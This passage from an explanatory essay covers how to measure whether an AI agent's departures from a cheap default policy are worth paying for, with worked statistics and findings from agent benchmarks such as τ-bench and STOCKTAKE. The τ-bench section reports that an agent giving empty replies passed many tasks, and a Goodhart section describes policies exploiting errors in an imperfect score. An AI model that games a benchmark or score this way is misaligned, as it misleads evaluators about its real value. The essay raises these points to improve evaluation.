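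The lender can do better by using a separate range for each case. The ceiling is then the average of *R*(*s*) times the distance in that case, which amounts to disagreement weighted by stakes. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 cases have $10 at stake and the other 10 have $5,000. An agent that departs in 100 of the small cases has a *D* of 10% and can gain at most $1 per case on average. An agent that departs in only 5 of the large ones has a *D* of 0.5% but could gain up to $25. (A single range of $5,000 for all cases would have put the first agent's ceiling at $500.)

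### The spread of outcome differences

Tracking error also has a counterpart, which is the standard deviation of the agent's outcome minus the default's over the same cases. In the worked example from the first section, the agent did $40 better than the default in 30 of 1,000 cases, $40 worse in 20, and the same in the rest. The standard deviation of these differences is $8.94. Dividing by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard error of $0.28, so the average benefit of $0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$0.15 to $0.95. Because this interval includes zero, 1,000 cases are not enough to establish that this agent beats the default.

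Testing the agent and the default on the same cases makes the comparison much less noisy. If outcomes vary from case to case with a standard deviation of $100, comparing 1,000 cases handled by the agent with 1,000 other cases handled by the default gives a standard error of $4.47, about 16 times the figure for shared cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about tests of language models. If one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, the gap could easily be due to chance, since each score has a standard deviation of about 5. But models of similar accuracy tend to get the same questions right, so comparing them question by question removes much of this noise.

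As with funds, the spread also depends on whether the departures succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent makes 50 departures, each equally likely to gain or lose $40. If they are independent, their total has a standard deviation of $283. If all 50 rest on one belief, say that prices are about to rise, the total is either a gain or a loss of $2,000. The case-by-case standard deviation is $40 either way. The principal can see the difference only by adding up the results by week or month and measuring how much those totals vary.

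### KL divergence

AI developers often use a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, to keep a model close to its starting point during training:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*a*|*s*) × log [π(*a*|*s*) / π₀(*a*|*s*)]

KL accounts for how unusual the agent's actions would be for the default. An agent that chooses between two actions 60:40 when the default chooses 50:50 has a distance of 0.10 and a KL of 0.02 (in natural logarithms). An agent that raises the probability of an action from 0.1% to 10.1% also has a distance of 0.10, but its KL is 0.37. The distance is never more than √(KL/2) (Pinsker's inequality), so a small KL guarantees a small distance.

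KL also adds up over a sequence of decisions, because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that the KL between two policies' complete sequences equals the sum of the expected KLs at each step, along the paths that the first policy takes.

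KL divergence is unsuitable for many defaults that a principal would use. A fixed rule gives zero probability to every action except the one it prescribes, so a single departure makes KL infinite. For a similar reason, Meng and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two. This measure is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

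A small KL is also weak evidence that outcomes have barely changed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the default's outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme results are not especially rare, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average outcome with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. As a simplified example, suppose a default produces a $1 million result once in a billion cases, and an agent does so once in 10,000. The agent's average is $100 higher, but its KL is only about 0.001. Its *D* is also small, at 0.0001, so this is another case of the problem of large stakes.

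Kwa and colleagues considered language models trained on an imperfect score, where extreme results would be errors in the score rather than real benefits. The two scoring models they tested appeared to be mostly light-tailed. When outcomes are light-tailed, a small KL divergence does imply a small change in the average.

### Agents that disagree with themselves

Most language-model agents pick their words partly at random, so the same agent may act differently each time it is given the same case. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models on 200 questions that required looking up several documents, ten times per question for each agent. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model. Mehta also estimated that ranking models by a single run puts them in the wrong order 29.3% of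 the time.

A principal who compares one run of an agent with the default will count some random variation between runs as departure. Suppose the agent disagrees with a fixed default in 12% of cases, and two runs of the agent on the same case disagree with each other in 9%. If the agent's most frequent choice in a case is the default, its chance of choosing something else is at most the chance that two of its runs differ. (Two runs agree with probability Σπ², where the π are the probabilities of the agent's possible choices, and this sum cannot exceed the largest π.) Random variation around the default can therefore explain at most 9 of the 12 percentage points, so the agent's most frequent choice must differ from the default in at least 3% of cases.

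If the default is noisy too, perhaps because it is a cheaper language model, its disagreement with itself also matters:

excess disagreement = disagreement between the two − average of their disagreements with themselves

This excess equals the average of ½ Σ(π − π₀)², which is zero only if the policies are identical. If the default also disagrees with itself 9% of the time, the excess is again 3 points. Estimating such a small difference takes many cases. With 100 cases, a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance, and even with 1,000 it is only about twice its standard error.

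The correction is for judging whether the agent has views of its own. It should not be used when calculating net value, because the principal bears the results of both random and deliberate departures.

Running the agent several times can reduce the noise. In Mehta's experiment, taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by no more than 2 points, because most errors were systematic. An early wrong step tended to lead every run to the same wrong answer. Accepting only answers on which all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points, to 87–88%, for three of the four models, and covered 54% to 62% of the questions. A principal could leave the other questions to the default, though three runs cost three times as much as one. The default may also do better on the questions where the runs agree, since those are probably easier.

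### The same advice in different words

Noise is even harder to handle when the agent's output is text. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulated and always gave the same response to the same request, so all variation came from the models. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 across runs, and the details entered into the tools scored 0.69. The final written answers matched exactly less than 5% of the time, even when the runs used the same tools in the same order.

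Comparing the written answers would put *D* near 1 even for an agent and a copy of itself, so the principal needs to translate each piece of advice into the act it recommends, such as "approve" or "order 40 units", and compare the acts.

Evaluators have to judge how finely to divide the acts. In Yagubyan's tasks, runs that varied in their choice of tools were correct less often, while variation in the details entered into the tools had no significant effect. Many of those differences in detail were trivial, such as "Alice" versus "alice". But the size of a stock order is also such a detail, and it is the shopkeeper's whole decision. If each exact quantity is its own category, an order of 101 units counts as a complete departure from an order of 100, so the average difference in units is more informative than the disagreement rate.

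Merging categories can reduce the distance but never increase it. Cremers and Petajisto calculated Active Share for industries as well as for individual shares, to separate moves between industries from choices of shares within them. A manager who swaps one bank for another of equal weight changes the figure for shares but not the one for industries. A principal can likewise calculate *D* at two levels, but should fix the categories before seeing the results. Otherwise the principal could easily choose categories that make the agent look as active or as passive as they want.

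### Small steps and different trajectories

Agents increasingly carry out tasks with dozens of steps, and small differences at each step can add up. If an agent has a 2% chance of departing from the default at each of 50 steps, it will depart at least once in about 64% of tasks. After the first departure, it may face situations that the default would never have reached, so the distance between whole trajectories (the full sequences of situations and actions) can be as large as 0.64. The gain per task is then at most 0.64 × *R*, about 32 times the limit of 0.02 × *R* that the departure rate per step would suggest.

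In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that deals with both wording and accumulation. They start two runs of an agent from the same point, use a language model to judge whether statements contradict each other, and add up the expected contradictions over all later turns. They developed the measure to test an agent's consistency with itself, but a principal could use the same idea to compare an agent with a default.

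Meng and colleagues provide evidence of how much a few small steps can matter. They compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct solutions. At each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step, they compared the two versions' probabilities. These were almost the same at more than 98% of positions with one training method and at more than 83% with another.

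The original model then wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, but the next token came from the trained model wherever the two differed by more than a set amount. With the first training method, replacing fewer than 4% of tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens with the original model's lowered its accuracy back to 8%. Most of the replaced tokens looked harmless, and a human reader would often have considered the two options interchangeable. The average distance per step can therefore be low even when a few changed steps account for nearly all of the difference in results.

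### Better trajectories without better steps

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared agents that act over many turns with a default. The default was a base model, mainly Qwen3-4B, and the agent was the same model after reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake on a grid without falling in (FrozenLake), writing a program and revising it after seeing test results (DeepCoder-MT), using software tools (BFCL), and querying a database (InterCode-SQL).

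To compare single steps fairly, situations were collected from the middle of tasks, half from the base model's runs and half from the trained model's. In each situation, 16 actions were drawn from both models and scored. The score was the move's exact calculated quality on FrozenLake and the share of tests the program passed on DeepCoder-MT. The trained model's actions were better in 42.8% of situations on FrozenLake and 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT, and their average quality was slightly lower than that of the base model's actions.

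Over whole tasks the trained model usually won, provided it had enough turns. These are the percentages of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts:

| Task | Base, quarter of turns | Trained, quarter of turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
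| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Much of the trained model's advantage seems to come from recovering from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues introduced an error and compared the next action, the trained model did better than the base model in 65.7% of situations on FrozenLake and 67.3% on DeepCoder-MT. Continuing from the same errors, it finished 51.3% of FrozenLake tasks against the base model's 38.6%, and 38.5% of DeepCoder-MT tasks against 22.9%. The advantage disappears when few turns are left and the model has less opportunity to recover.

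The FrozenLake score for a single step assumes perfect play afterward, so it may undervalue a cautious move that suits a player who will make mistakes later. Still, a principal who compared the two models only step by step would have concluded that the training was slightly harmful, and one who looked only at completed tasks under a generous limit would have missed the losses under a tight limit. The comparison needs to cover the whole task under the limits that will apply in practice.

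Step and trajectory probabilities show a similar contrast. On a set of command-line tasks, the trained model's actions had an average negative log-likelihood of 12.20 under the base model, only a little higher than the 10.25 for the base model's own actions. But the trained model's successful trajectories were far more probable under the trained model than under the base model, by about 228 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 26 for the base model's successful trajectories. Matching trajectories of similar length still left a gap of 186.

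The figures for single actions, however, cover only the action, while those for trajectories also include the model's written reasoning. Some of the large gap may therefore come from differences in wording rather than in actions.

### What if the agent is for emergencies?

An agent that has never departed from the default could still earn its fee in rare cases that haven't yet come up. If its true departure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no departures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* cases without a departure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

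Doctors use this rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. The paper credits the formula to Hanley and advises using it when there are more than 30 cases.

After 300 cases without a departure, the departure rate could still be 1%. If the rare cases have $100,000 at stake, departures at that rate could be worth up to $1,000 per case, averaged over all cases, so the seller's claim could still be true. But the longer the record without a departure, the more each departure would have to be worth to cover the extra cost. The break-even gain per departure is at least *c* × *n*/3, where *c* is the extra cost per case and *n* is the number of cases. At an extra cost of $0.50 per case, that is $50 after 300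 cases and $5,000 after 30,000.

The rule also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. A thousand orders placed in ordinary months are little evidence of what an agent would do if a port closed. Asking the seller which emergencies the agent is meant to handle, and then testing it on past or invented examples, is more efficient. If the agent follows the default in all 60 of 60 such tests, it probably departs from the default in no more than 5% of emergencies of that kind.

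Testing many kinds of emergency at once requires a wider margin, a problem that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses. With 20 kinds and 60 examples of each, a simple correction raises the limit from 5% to about 10% so that it holds for all 20 together.

### Why departure is not enough

An agent must depart from the default to improve on it, because the ceiling on its gain is zero when *D* is zero. But *D* measures only the size of the departure, not whether it helps. If refusals drive customers away and are worth only $1 instead of $15, the complaints agent loses $1.40 per complaint instead of gaining $1.40, and its distance from the default is still 0.20.

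An agent can also depart from the default without using any judgment. One that chose between refund, replacement and refusal by rolling a die would have a *D* of 0.67 against a default that always gives refunds. An agent could therefore meet a contract's minimum *D* without judgment, just as a fund could keep a promise to hold its Active Share above 90%. The departures help only if the agent's choices turn out better than the default's would have, and the principal usually sees only one of those outcomes.

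## Which default should the agent be compared with?

An agent's departure rate and its gain both depend on which default the principal compares it with. Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026), in *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, simulated 200 days in a care home with 30 residents and measured loneliness on a scale from 0 to 1. Average loneliness ended at 0.717 with no intervention, 0.687 when a language model set the programme of social events and home visits, and 0.674 with a fixed programme. With four runs of each, the gap between the model and the fixed programme could easily be due to chance. On these results, a care home would have had a reason to pay for the model only if it had previously been doing nothing.

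### The candidates

| Default | Example | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, or always giving the same answer | Leaving every booking as it is | The agent's actions do more good than harm |
| The base rate | Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day, where it rains on 30% of days | The agent can tell cases apart |
| A textbook rule | Ordering stock up to a fixed level | The agent adds something to standard methods |
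| A simple learning algorithm | Repeating what has worked best so far | The agent does more than learn from past results |
| A cheaper model | A smaller model with the same instructions | The expensive model's extra ability matters for this task |
| The principal's existing practice | A buyer's own judgment | Switching to the agent would improve results |

For a trading agent, the equivalent of doing nothing is to buy the whole market and hold it. For a forecaster, a market price is often a better default than the base rate.

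Existing practice is the right default for deciding whether to switch, but it can make the agent look like a better purchase than it is. Suppose a shop earns $50 a week from a product when the owner orders by feel, $60 with the textbook formula, and $63 with an agent that costs an extra $5. Compared with the owner's habit, the agent gains $13 for $5. But the formula would have provided $10 of that for almost nothing, so the agent adds only $3 and the shop should use the formula instead. In general:

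gain over existing practice = (best cheap option − existing practice) + (agent − best cheap option)

Only the second part is a reason to pay for the agent. But the cheap option has to be one the principal would use. If the owner has known about the formula for years and never applied it, the realistic alternative to the agent is still ordering by feel.

A fixed rule can also be a weak default if its settings are poor. The best method in the care-home study used a language model only to assess residents, while explicit formulas adjusted the programme. Loneliness ended at 0.607, 10% lower than with the fixed programme. In every run, the formulas gradually expanded home visits to the simulation's limits. Zhong and colleagues did not test a fixed programme with the maximum number of visits from the first day, which might have done at least as well because visits had no cost in the simulation.

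### Choosing before the results are in

Choosing the default after seeing the results can make the agent look better or worse than it is. Suppose five cheap options are equally good, and the measured result of each has an independent standard error of $1 per case. On average, the best-looking option will appear $1.16 per case better than it is, and the worst-looking one $1.16 worse. A seller who compares the agent with the worst-looking option will therefore overstate its gain by $1.16 per case on average, and a sceptic who uses the best-looking one will understate it by the same amount. The principal can avoid both errors by testing the cheap options on past cases and choosing the best one before the agent's trial begins.

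The principal can also choose the default closest to the agent's behaviour. To do this, the principal calculates the distance *D* from the agent to each candidate and picks the candidate with the smallest *D*, much as Cremers and Petajisto did with stock indexes. The principal can do this before knowing any outcomes. If an agent matches the textbook formula in 97% of cases and the owner's habit in 40%, the shop is mostly paying for advice that the formula would also give.

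The closest default may be a bad one, though. An agent that copies a poor rule and corrects a few of its worst mistakes will show a positive gain over that rule, even if a better rule would beat both. The principal should therefore compare the agent with the best cheap option when deciding whether to buy it, and with the closest default to help explain what the agent is doing. In both comparisons, the default must have the same information, possible actions and deadlines as the agent, because the principal could not have used a rule that relies on hindsight.

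### Skill scores and weather forecasts

Gains are hard to compare across tasks, because a saving of $500 might be nearly everything that was possible in one task and very little in another. A skill score solves this by giving the default a score of 0 and a stronger reference policy a score of 1:

skill = (agent's result − default's result) / (reference's result − default's result)

Skill scores come from weather forecasting. There the default is usually climatology (the long-run average for the place and time of year) or persistence (the forecast that tomorrow will be like today), and the reference is a perfect forecast.

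An early case shows why forecasters needed skill scores. In 1884, John Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps reported that 2,708 of his 2,803 tornado forecasts (96.6%) had been correct. Critics soon pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 2,752 times (98.2%). Finley's skill score was therefore (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86.

The choice between climatology and persistence matters too. Suppose a day's temperature differs from the seasonal average with a variance of 1, and the differences on successive days have a correlation of *ρ*. The mean squared error of climatology is then 1 and that of persistence is 2(1 − *ρ*), so persistence is better only if *ρ* is above 0.5. Forecasting tomorrow's difference as *ρ* times today's is better than either, with an error of 1 − *ρ*².

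If *ρ* is 0.6, the three errors are 1, 0.80 and 0.64. A forecasting service with an error of 0.70 has a skill of 0.30 against climatology, 0.125 against persistence and −0.09 against the blend. All three defaults are easy to calculate from past records, so the service is worth paying for only if nobody has thought of using the blend.

### Decision curve analysis

Finley's skill score understates how useful his forecasts were. A tornado followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts, while tornadoes occurred in less than 2% of all cases. Accuracy also penalizes a false alarm and a missed tornado equally, although most people would much rather have the false alarm.

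Medicine has the same problem with tests for disease, and decision curve analysis is one solution. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains how the method compares a test or model with two defaults, treating everyone and treating no one. Which default is harder to beat depends on how the doctor and patient weigh unnecessary treatment against missed disease.

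They express this as a threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which treatment is worthwhile. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it from the benefit *P* of treating someone who has the disease and the harm *L* of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile if *p* × *P* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, so the threshold is *L* / (*L* + *P*). A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and regards missing a cancer as 9 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The value of a test is then:

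net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, and *w* is the odds at the threshold, *p_t* / (1 − *p_t*). Treating no one has a net benefit of 0.

Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical study of men whose blood test suggests possible prostate cancer. Of these men, 10% have a dangerous cancer, and a second test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. At a threshold of 10%, *w* is 1/9:

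- Second test: 0.40 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.03
- Biopsy for everyone: 1 × 0.10 − 1 × 0.90 × 1/9 = 0
- Biopsy for no one: 0

The second test is as good as finding 3 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies, so it beats both defaults. But for a more worried patient with a threshold of 5%, the test has a net benefit of 0.035, compared with 0.053 for biopsying everyone. The test beats both defaults only for thresholds between about 7% and 31%. Vickers and colleagues consider thresholds above 20% unreasonable for this decision.

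The test may also be costly or unpleasant. To account for this, the doctor decides the most patients they would be willing to give a perfect test to find one cancer, and subtracts one divided by that number from the net benefit. If that number is 50, the net benefit at the 10% threshold falls from 0.03 to 0.01. This subtraction plays the same role as the extra cost *c* of an AI agent.

By the same formula, Finley's forecasts beat both constant answers for anyone whose threshold for taking shelter is a tornado risk between 0.9% and 28%. They scored lower on accuracy than always answering "no tornado" because accuracy implies a threshold of 50%.

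### Agents that do nothing

Researchers have sometimes tested AI agents without checking how well an agent would score by doing nothing. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark from the company Sierra, agents deal with simulated customers of an airline or a shop. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that gave only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

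The do-nothing agent passed because some customers ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark counts these tasks as solved if the agent leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, where a language model acting as judge accepted empty replies to questions that have no answer.

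Several later models also scored below 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 14 models' results on 50 of the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, GPT-5 on its medium setting 30%, and DeepSeek R1 10%. If doing nothing passes 38% of these 50 tasks, Opus 4.1 has a skill score of (54 − 38) / (100 − 38), or 0.26, and GPT-5 has −0.13. The Opus run cost $180.49, or $6.68 for each of the 27 tasks it passed, but it passed only 8 more tasks than doing nothing would, at $22.56 each. Opus passed 16 more tasks than o4-mini on its low setting, a cheaper model, at an extra cost of about $10 per additional task.

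An agent that scores below 38% may still be useful. Doing nothing fails every task that requires a change, and GPT-5 may have passed several of those while making unwanted changes in others. Reporting separate scores for tasks that require a change and tasks that don't would show whether this happened. Leaving the database alone is also the right decision in the impossible tasks, although a real customer would want to know why their ticket cannot be changed.

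Repairs have been partial. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the code for the 2025 paper, includes a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38%, but it is unclear whether Sierra adopted it. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announces stricter scoring and corrections to wrong answers and ambiguous tasks, but gives no new score for the do-nothing agent. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned set that keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, mainly because the others had faulty answer keys or instructions.

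*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that, after the first repairs, an empty run still passed 5 of the 115 shop tasks in τ-bench. If a benchmark scores only the final state of a database, an agent that does nothing will pass every task where the right decision is to change nothing. Such a benchmark should publish the do-nothing score next to the agents' scores. The checklist from Zhu and colleagues includes baseline comparisons of this kind.

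### STOCKTAKE: a textbook rule and a fair reference

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a textbook rule as the default, which is harder to beat than doing nothing. Each week for 26 weeks, the agent orders stock for an electronics importer and writes down its reasons. Six conditions can change: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality, and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only imperfect signs of these, such as waiting times at the port.

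Sea freight normally costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. Every unit of unmet demand costs $20, and every unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. A random seed determines the hidden conditions for all 26 weeks, and the agent's actions cannot change them, so every policy tested on the same seed faces the same events.

The default is the same kind of formula as the shopkeeper's. It ignores all the signs and aims for a fixed stock level:

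*S* = *μL* + *zσ*√*L*

Average weekly demand *μ* is 20, its standard deviation *σ* is 4, and the period to cover, *L*, is 4 weeks. The safety factor *z* is 1.67, based on comparing the cost of running out with the cost of holding stock. That makes *S* about 93 units. The rule always orders from the same supplier by the same route.

The reference policy is a program that receives the same weekly information as the agent. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest action from a short menu. Deb and Krishnan kept the hidden conditions from the program because otherwise the agent's shortfall would have reflected both missing information and bad decisions.

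On seed 1, the default cost $9,101, the reference averaged $6,932 over 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Since lower costs are better, the order of subtraction is reversed:

skill = (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 562 / 2,169 = 0.26

Sonnet saved the importer $562, or about $22 a week, before the price of running the model. Over all fifty seeds, the results were:

| Model | Average skill | Median skill | Seeds where it beat the rule | Hidden problems named |
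|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 | 88% |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 | 84% |

All four models recognised most of the problems, usually within a week. Grok and DeepSeek were slightly faster than the other two, but on average they did worse than a rule that does not detect problems at all. DeepSeek beat the rule on more than half of the seeds, so its negative average difference from the rule comes from large losses on the others.

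In one run, DeepSeek recognised a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight, and ordered 80 units when it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week. Its skill score was −1.45. On seed 1, Sonnet made the opposite mistake. It recognised that the port was congested but counted the goods stuck there as available stock, so it stopped ordering by sea and had nothing to sell for four weeks. The reference kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the congestion cleared.

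In long disruptions, stock was still too low at the end of 34% to 43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly identified a problem. Deb and Krishnan warn against blaming all of these shortages on bad decisions, since severe problems are easier to notice and harder to prevent.

The skill scores come from only one run per model on each seed. They can be extreme on seeds where the default and the reference cost nearly the same, and the averages leave out one seed where the default cost less than the reference. Deb and Krishnan also picked the fifty seeds from a pool of 200, favouring those with several problems at once and discarding those where the two policies cost about the same. The results therefore provide little evidence about quiet periods, when a simple rule is hardest to improve on.

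The reference also has an advantage, because it uses the true probabilities behind the simulation, while the agents get only a description in words. The default has a smaller advantage, because its demand figures match the simulation's normal conditions, whereas a real importer would have to estimate demand. The study covers one product, one set of instructions and four models, which Deb and Krishnan tested by July 2026.

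### When an agent beats a simple algorithm

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet beat a textbook rule, and so did the inventory-ordering agent of Baek and colleagues, on average. A simple learning algorithm is a harder test. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) compared language models with such an algorithm in the search for investment factors. A factor is a characteristic, such as recent price gains, used to rank shares in the hope that the ranking predicts returns.

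A script, a bandit and a language model each chose which families of factors to try on ten years of Chinese share data. The script went through the families in a fixed order. The bandit, a standard algorithm for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, tried families more often if they had recently done well. A fixed statistical test then decided which factors to accept, using only returns from after each proposal.

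In the smaller library of four families, 40% of the script's proposals became good factors that were still in use at the end, compared with 47% for both the bandit and Google's Gemini. All three language models beat the script in both libraries and from every starting year, but they did not consistently beat the bandit. In the larger library of nine families, two models were ahead of the bandit from three of the four starting years, and the third was behind it from all four. A firm that compared the language model only with the script would have paid for an improvement that it could have gotten from the bandit for almost nothing.

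All three models did better than the bandit before 2020 and worse afterward. Qu and colleagues suggest that a language model starts with useful general knowledge about factors, which the bandit later learns from results. If so, the model is most useful when there is little experience to learn from. The models' training data may also have included some of this history, but that would probably have helped them most in the later years.

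The statistical test eliminated another apparent advantage, which was that Gemini let in fewer weak factors. When Qu and colleagues accepted every proposal after a waiting period, the script let in 196 weak factors per run, the bandit 190 and Gemini 78. With the test, the numbers were 11.7, 9.4 and 11.7. Gemini's judgment was therefore valuable only to a firm without a good test. However, the test typically took about 500 trading days to accept a good factor, and the resulting portfolio had a lower return for its risk than one built by accepting every proposal.

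The language models' clearest advantage was that they could write their own diagnostic programs, which the bandit could not do. In a separate experiment, a factor in use had developed a hidden fault, and the agent had to choose a remedy. It could rely on a fixed menu of three diagnostic tools or write a small program. Qu and colleagues scored each choice by how far it fell short of the best remedy. Writing programs reduced this shortfall significantly for three of the six models they could evaluate and made no clear difference for the other three. A seventh model never produced a working program within its budget.

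The comparison favoured the agents that wrote programs because Qu and colleagues deliberately chose five kinds of fault that the menu's tools could not detect. For a firm, the value of an agent that can write programs depends on how often its existing tools miss a fault, and on whether adding another tool to the menu would cost less than the agent.

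## How can one find out what the default would have achieved?

A principal can take only one action in each case, so it sees only that action's outcome. If an agent refuses a refund that the default would have granted, the shop sees the result of the refusal but not what would have happened after a refund. When the agent and the default choose the same action, the observed outcome applies to both. The default's outcome is therefore missing only when they differ, and those are the cases that determine whether the agent is worth having.

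*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether software would decide better than its loan officers. The company had repayment records for every loan the officers had approved, so it could check whether the software would have been right to reject any of those borrowers. It could not check whether the software would have been right to approve people the officers had rejected, because those applicants never received loans. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

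The best method is to run both policies on the same events. If that is impossible, the principal can choose at random which policy acts. The weakest method is to work out the default's results from old records.

### Replaying the same events

Replay works when events don't depend on what the policies do. Forecasts don't change the weather, so a principal can test any two forecasting methods on ten years of weather records. A simulation can allow the same kind of comparison between policies that take actions, as STOCKTAKE did by fixing the hidden conditions for all 26 weeks in advance.

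Business records are harder to replay because past actions shaped them. If a shop stocked 20 units and sold all 20, its owner knows only that demand was at least 20. If the formula would have ordered 30, the owner has to guess how many of the other 10 would have sold. Traders have a similar problem when they replay large orders that were never placed, because those orders would have moved the price. Both policies must also use only information available at the time, which is hard to guarantee for a language model whose training data may cover the period.

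### Assigning cases at random

If replay is impossible, the principal can toss a coin in each case to decide whether the agent's or the default's decision takes effect. The two groups then differ only by chance, so the difference between their average outcomes is an estimate of the agent's gain per case, *d* × *g*.

The drawback is that this can take a very large number of cases. If outcomes have a standard deviation of *σ* and each policy handles half of *n* cases, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2*σ*/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for *n* gives:

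*n* = 4 × 2.8² × *σ*² / difference²

Suppose *σ* is 0.5, which is typical of outcomes that are either a success (1) or a failure (0). The agent departs in 5% of cases and gains 0.2 on each departure, so the difference over all cases is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. The formula then requires 78,400 cases.

The two policies choose the same action in 95% of these cases, so those cases add only noise to the comparison. If the principal tosses the coin only when the policies disagree, the difference to detect is 0.2 and the formula gives a sample size of only 196 disagreements. The policies disagree in one case in 20, so collecting 196 disagreements takes 3,920 cases. In general, the number of cases falls by a factor of 1/*d* (here 20), and the number of coin tosses by a factor of 1/*d*² (here 400).

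| Design | Disagreements needed | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise and compare all cases | – | 78,400 |
| Randomise disagreements, half to each policy | 196 | 3,920 |
| Randomise disagreements, one in ten to the default | 544 | about 10,900 |
| Replay, with both outcomes visible | 98 | 1,960 |

The third design suits a principal who expects the agent to be better and wants the default to decide few cases. It takes more cases in total, but only about 54 go to the default, compared with 98 under an even split. The figure for replay applies when luck affects the two outcomes independently. If the same luck affects both, replay needs even fewer cases.

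The saving comes from comparing only the cases where the two policies disagree. A principal who has already randomised every case can get the same saving afterward if the records show what both policies would have done in each one.

*Efficiently Evaluating Targeting Policies* (Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis, 2020) recommends a related method for marketing. Companies often assign customers at random to an existing policy or a new one and compare the two groups' overall results. In the recommended method, the company instead assigns customers at random to marketing actions, such as receiving a particular offer. It can then use the data to evaluate any policy, including one it designs after the experiment. When two policies recommend the same action for a customer, the method counts the difference between the policies as zero for that customer, which makes the comparison more precise.

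These calculations rest on three assumptions. The principal must know both decisions before acting, so the agent has to run in every case. An action must also have the same effect whichever policy chose it. If the agent's refunds come with a kinder letter than the default's, they are not the same action, and cases where the two policies seem to agree become relevant to the comparison. Finally, the action taken in one case must not affect another case, as it would if a generous refund encouraged the customer's friends to complain.

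The figure of 196 also assumes that outcomes vary as much among disagreements as elsewhere. Policies probably disagree most often in unusual cases, where outcomes may vary more. If the standard deviation there were 1 instead of 0.5, the test would need 784 disagreements. It would need even more if many departures from the default rested on the same belief, because they would succeed or fail together.

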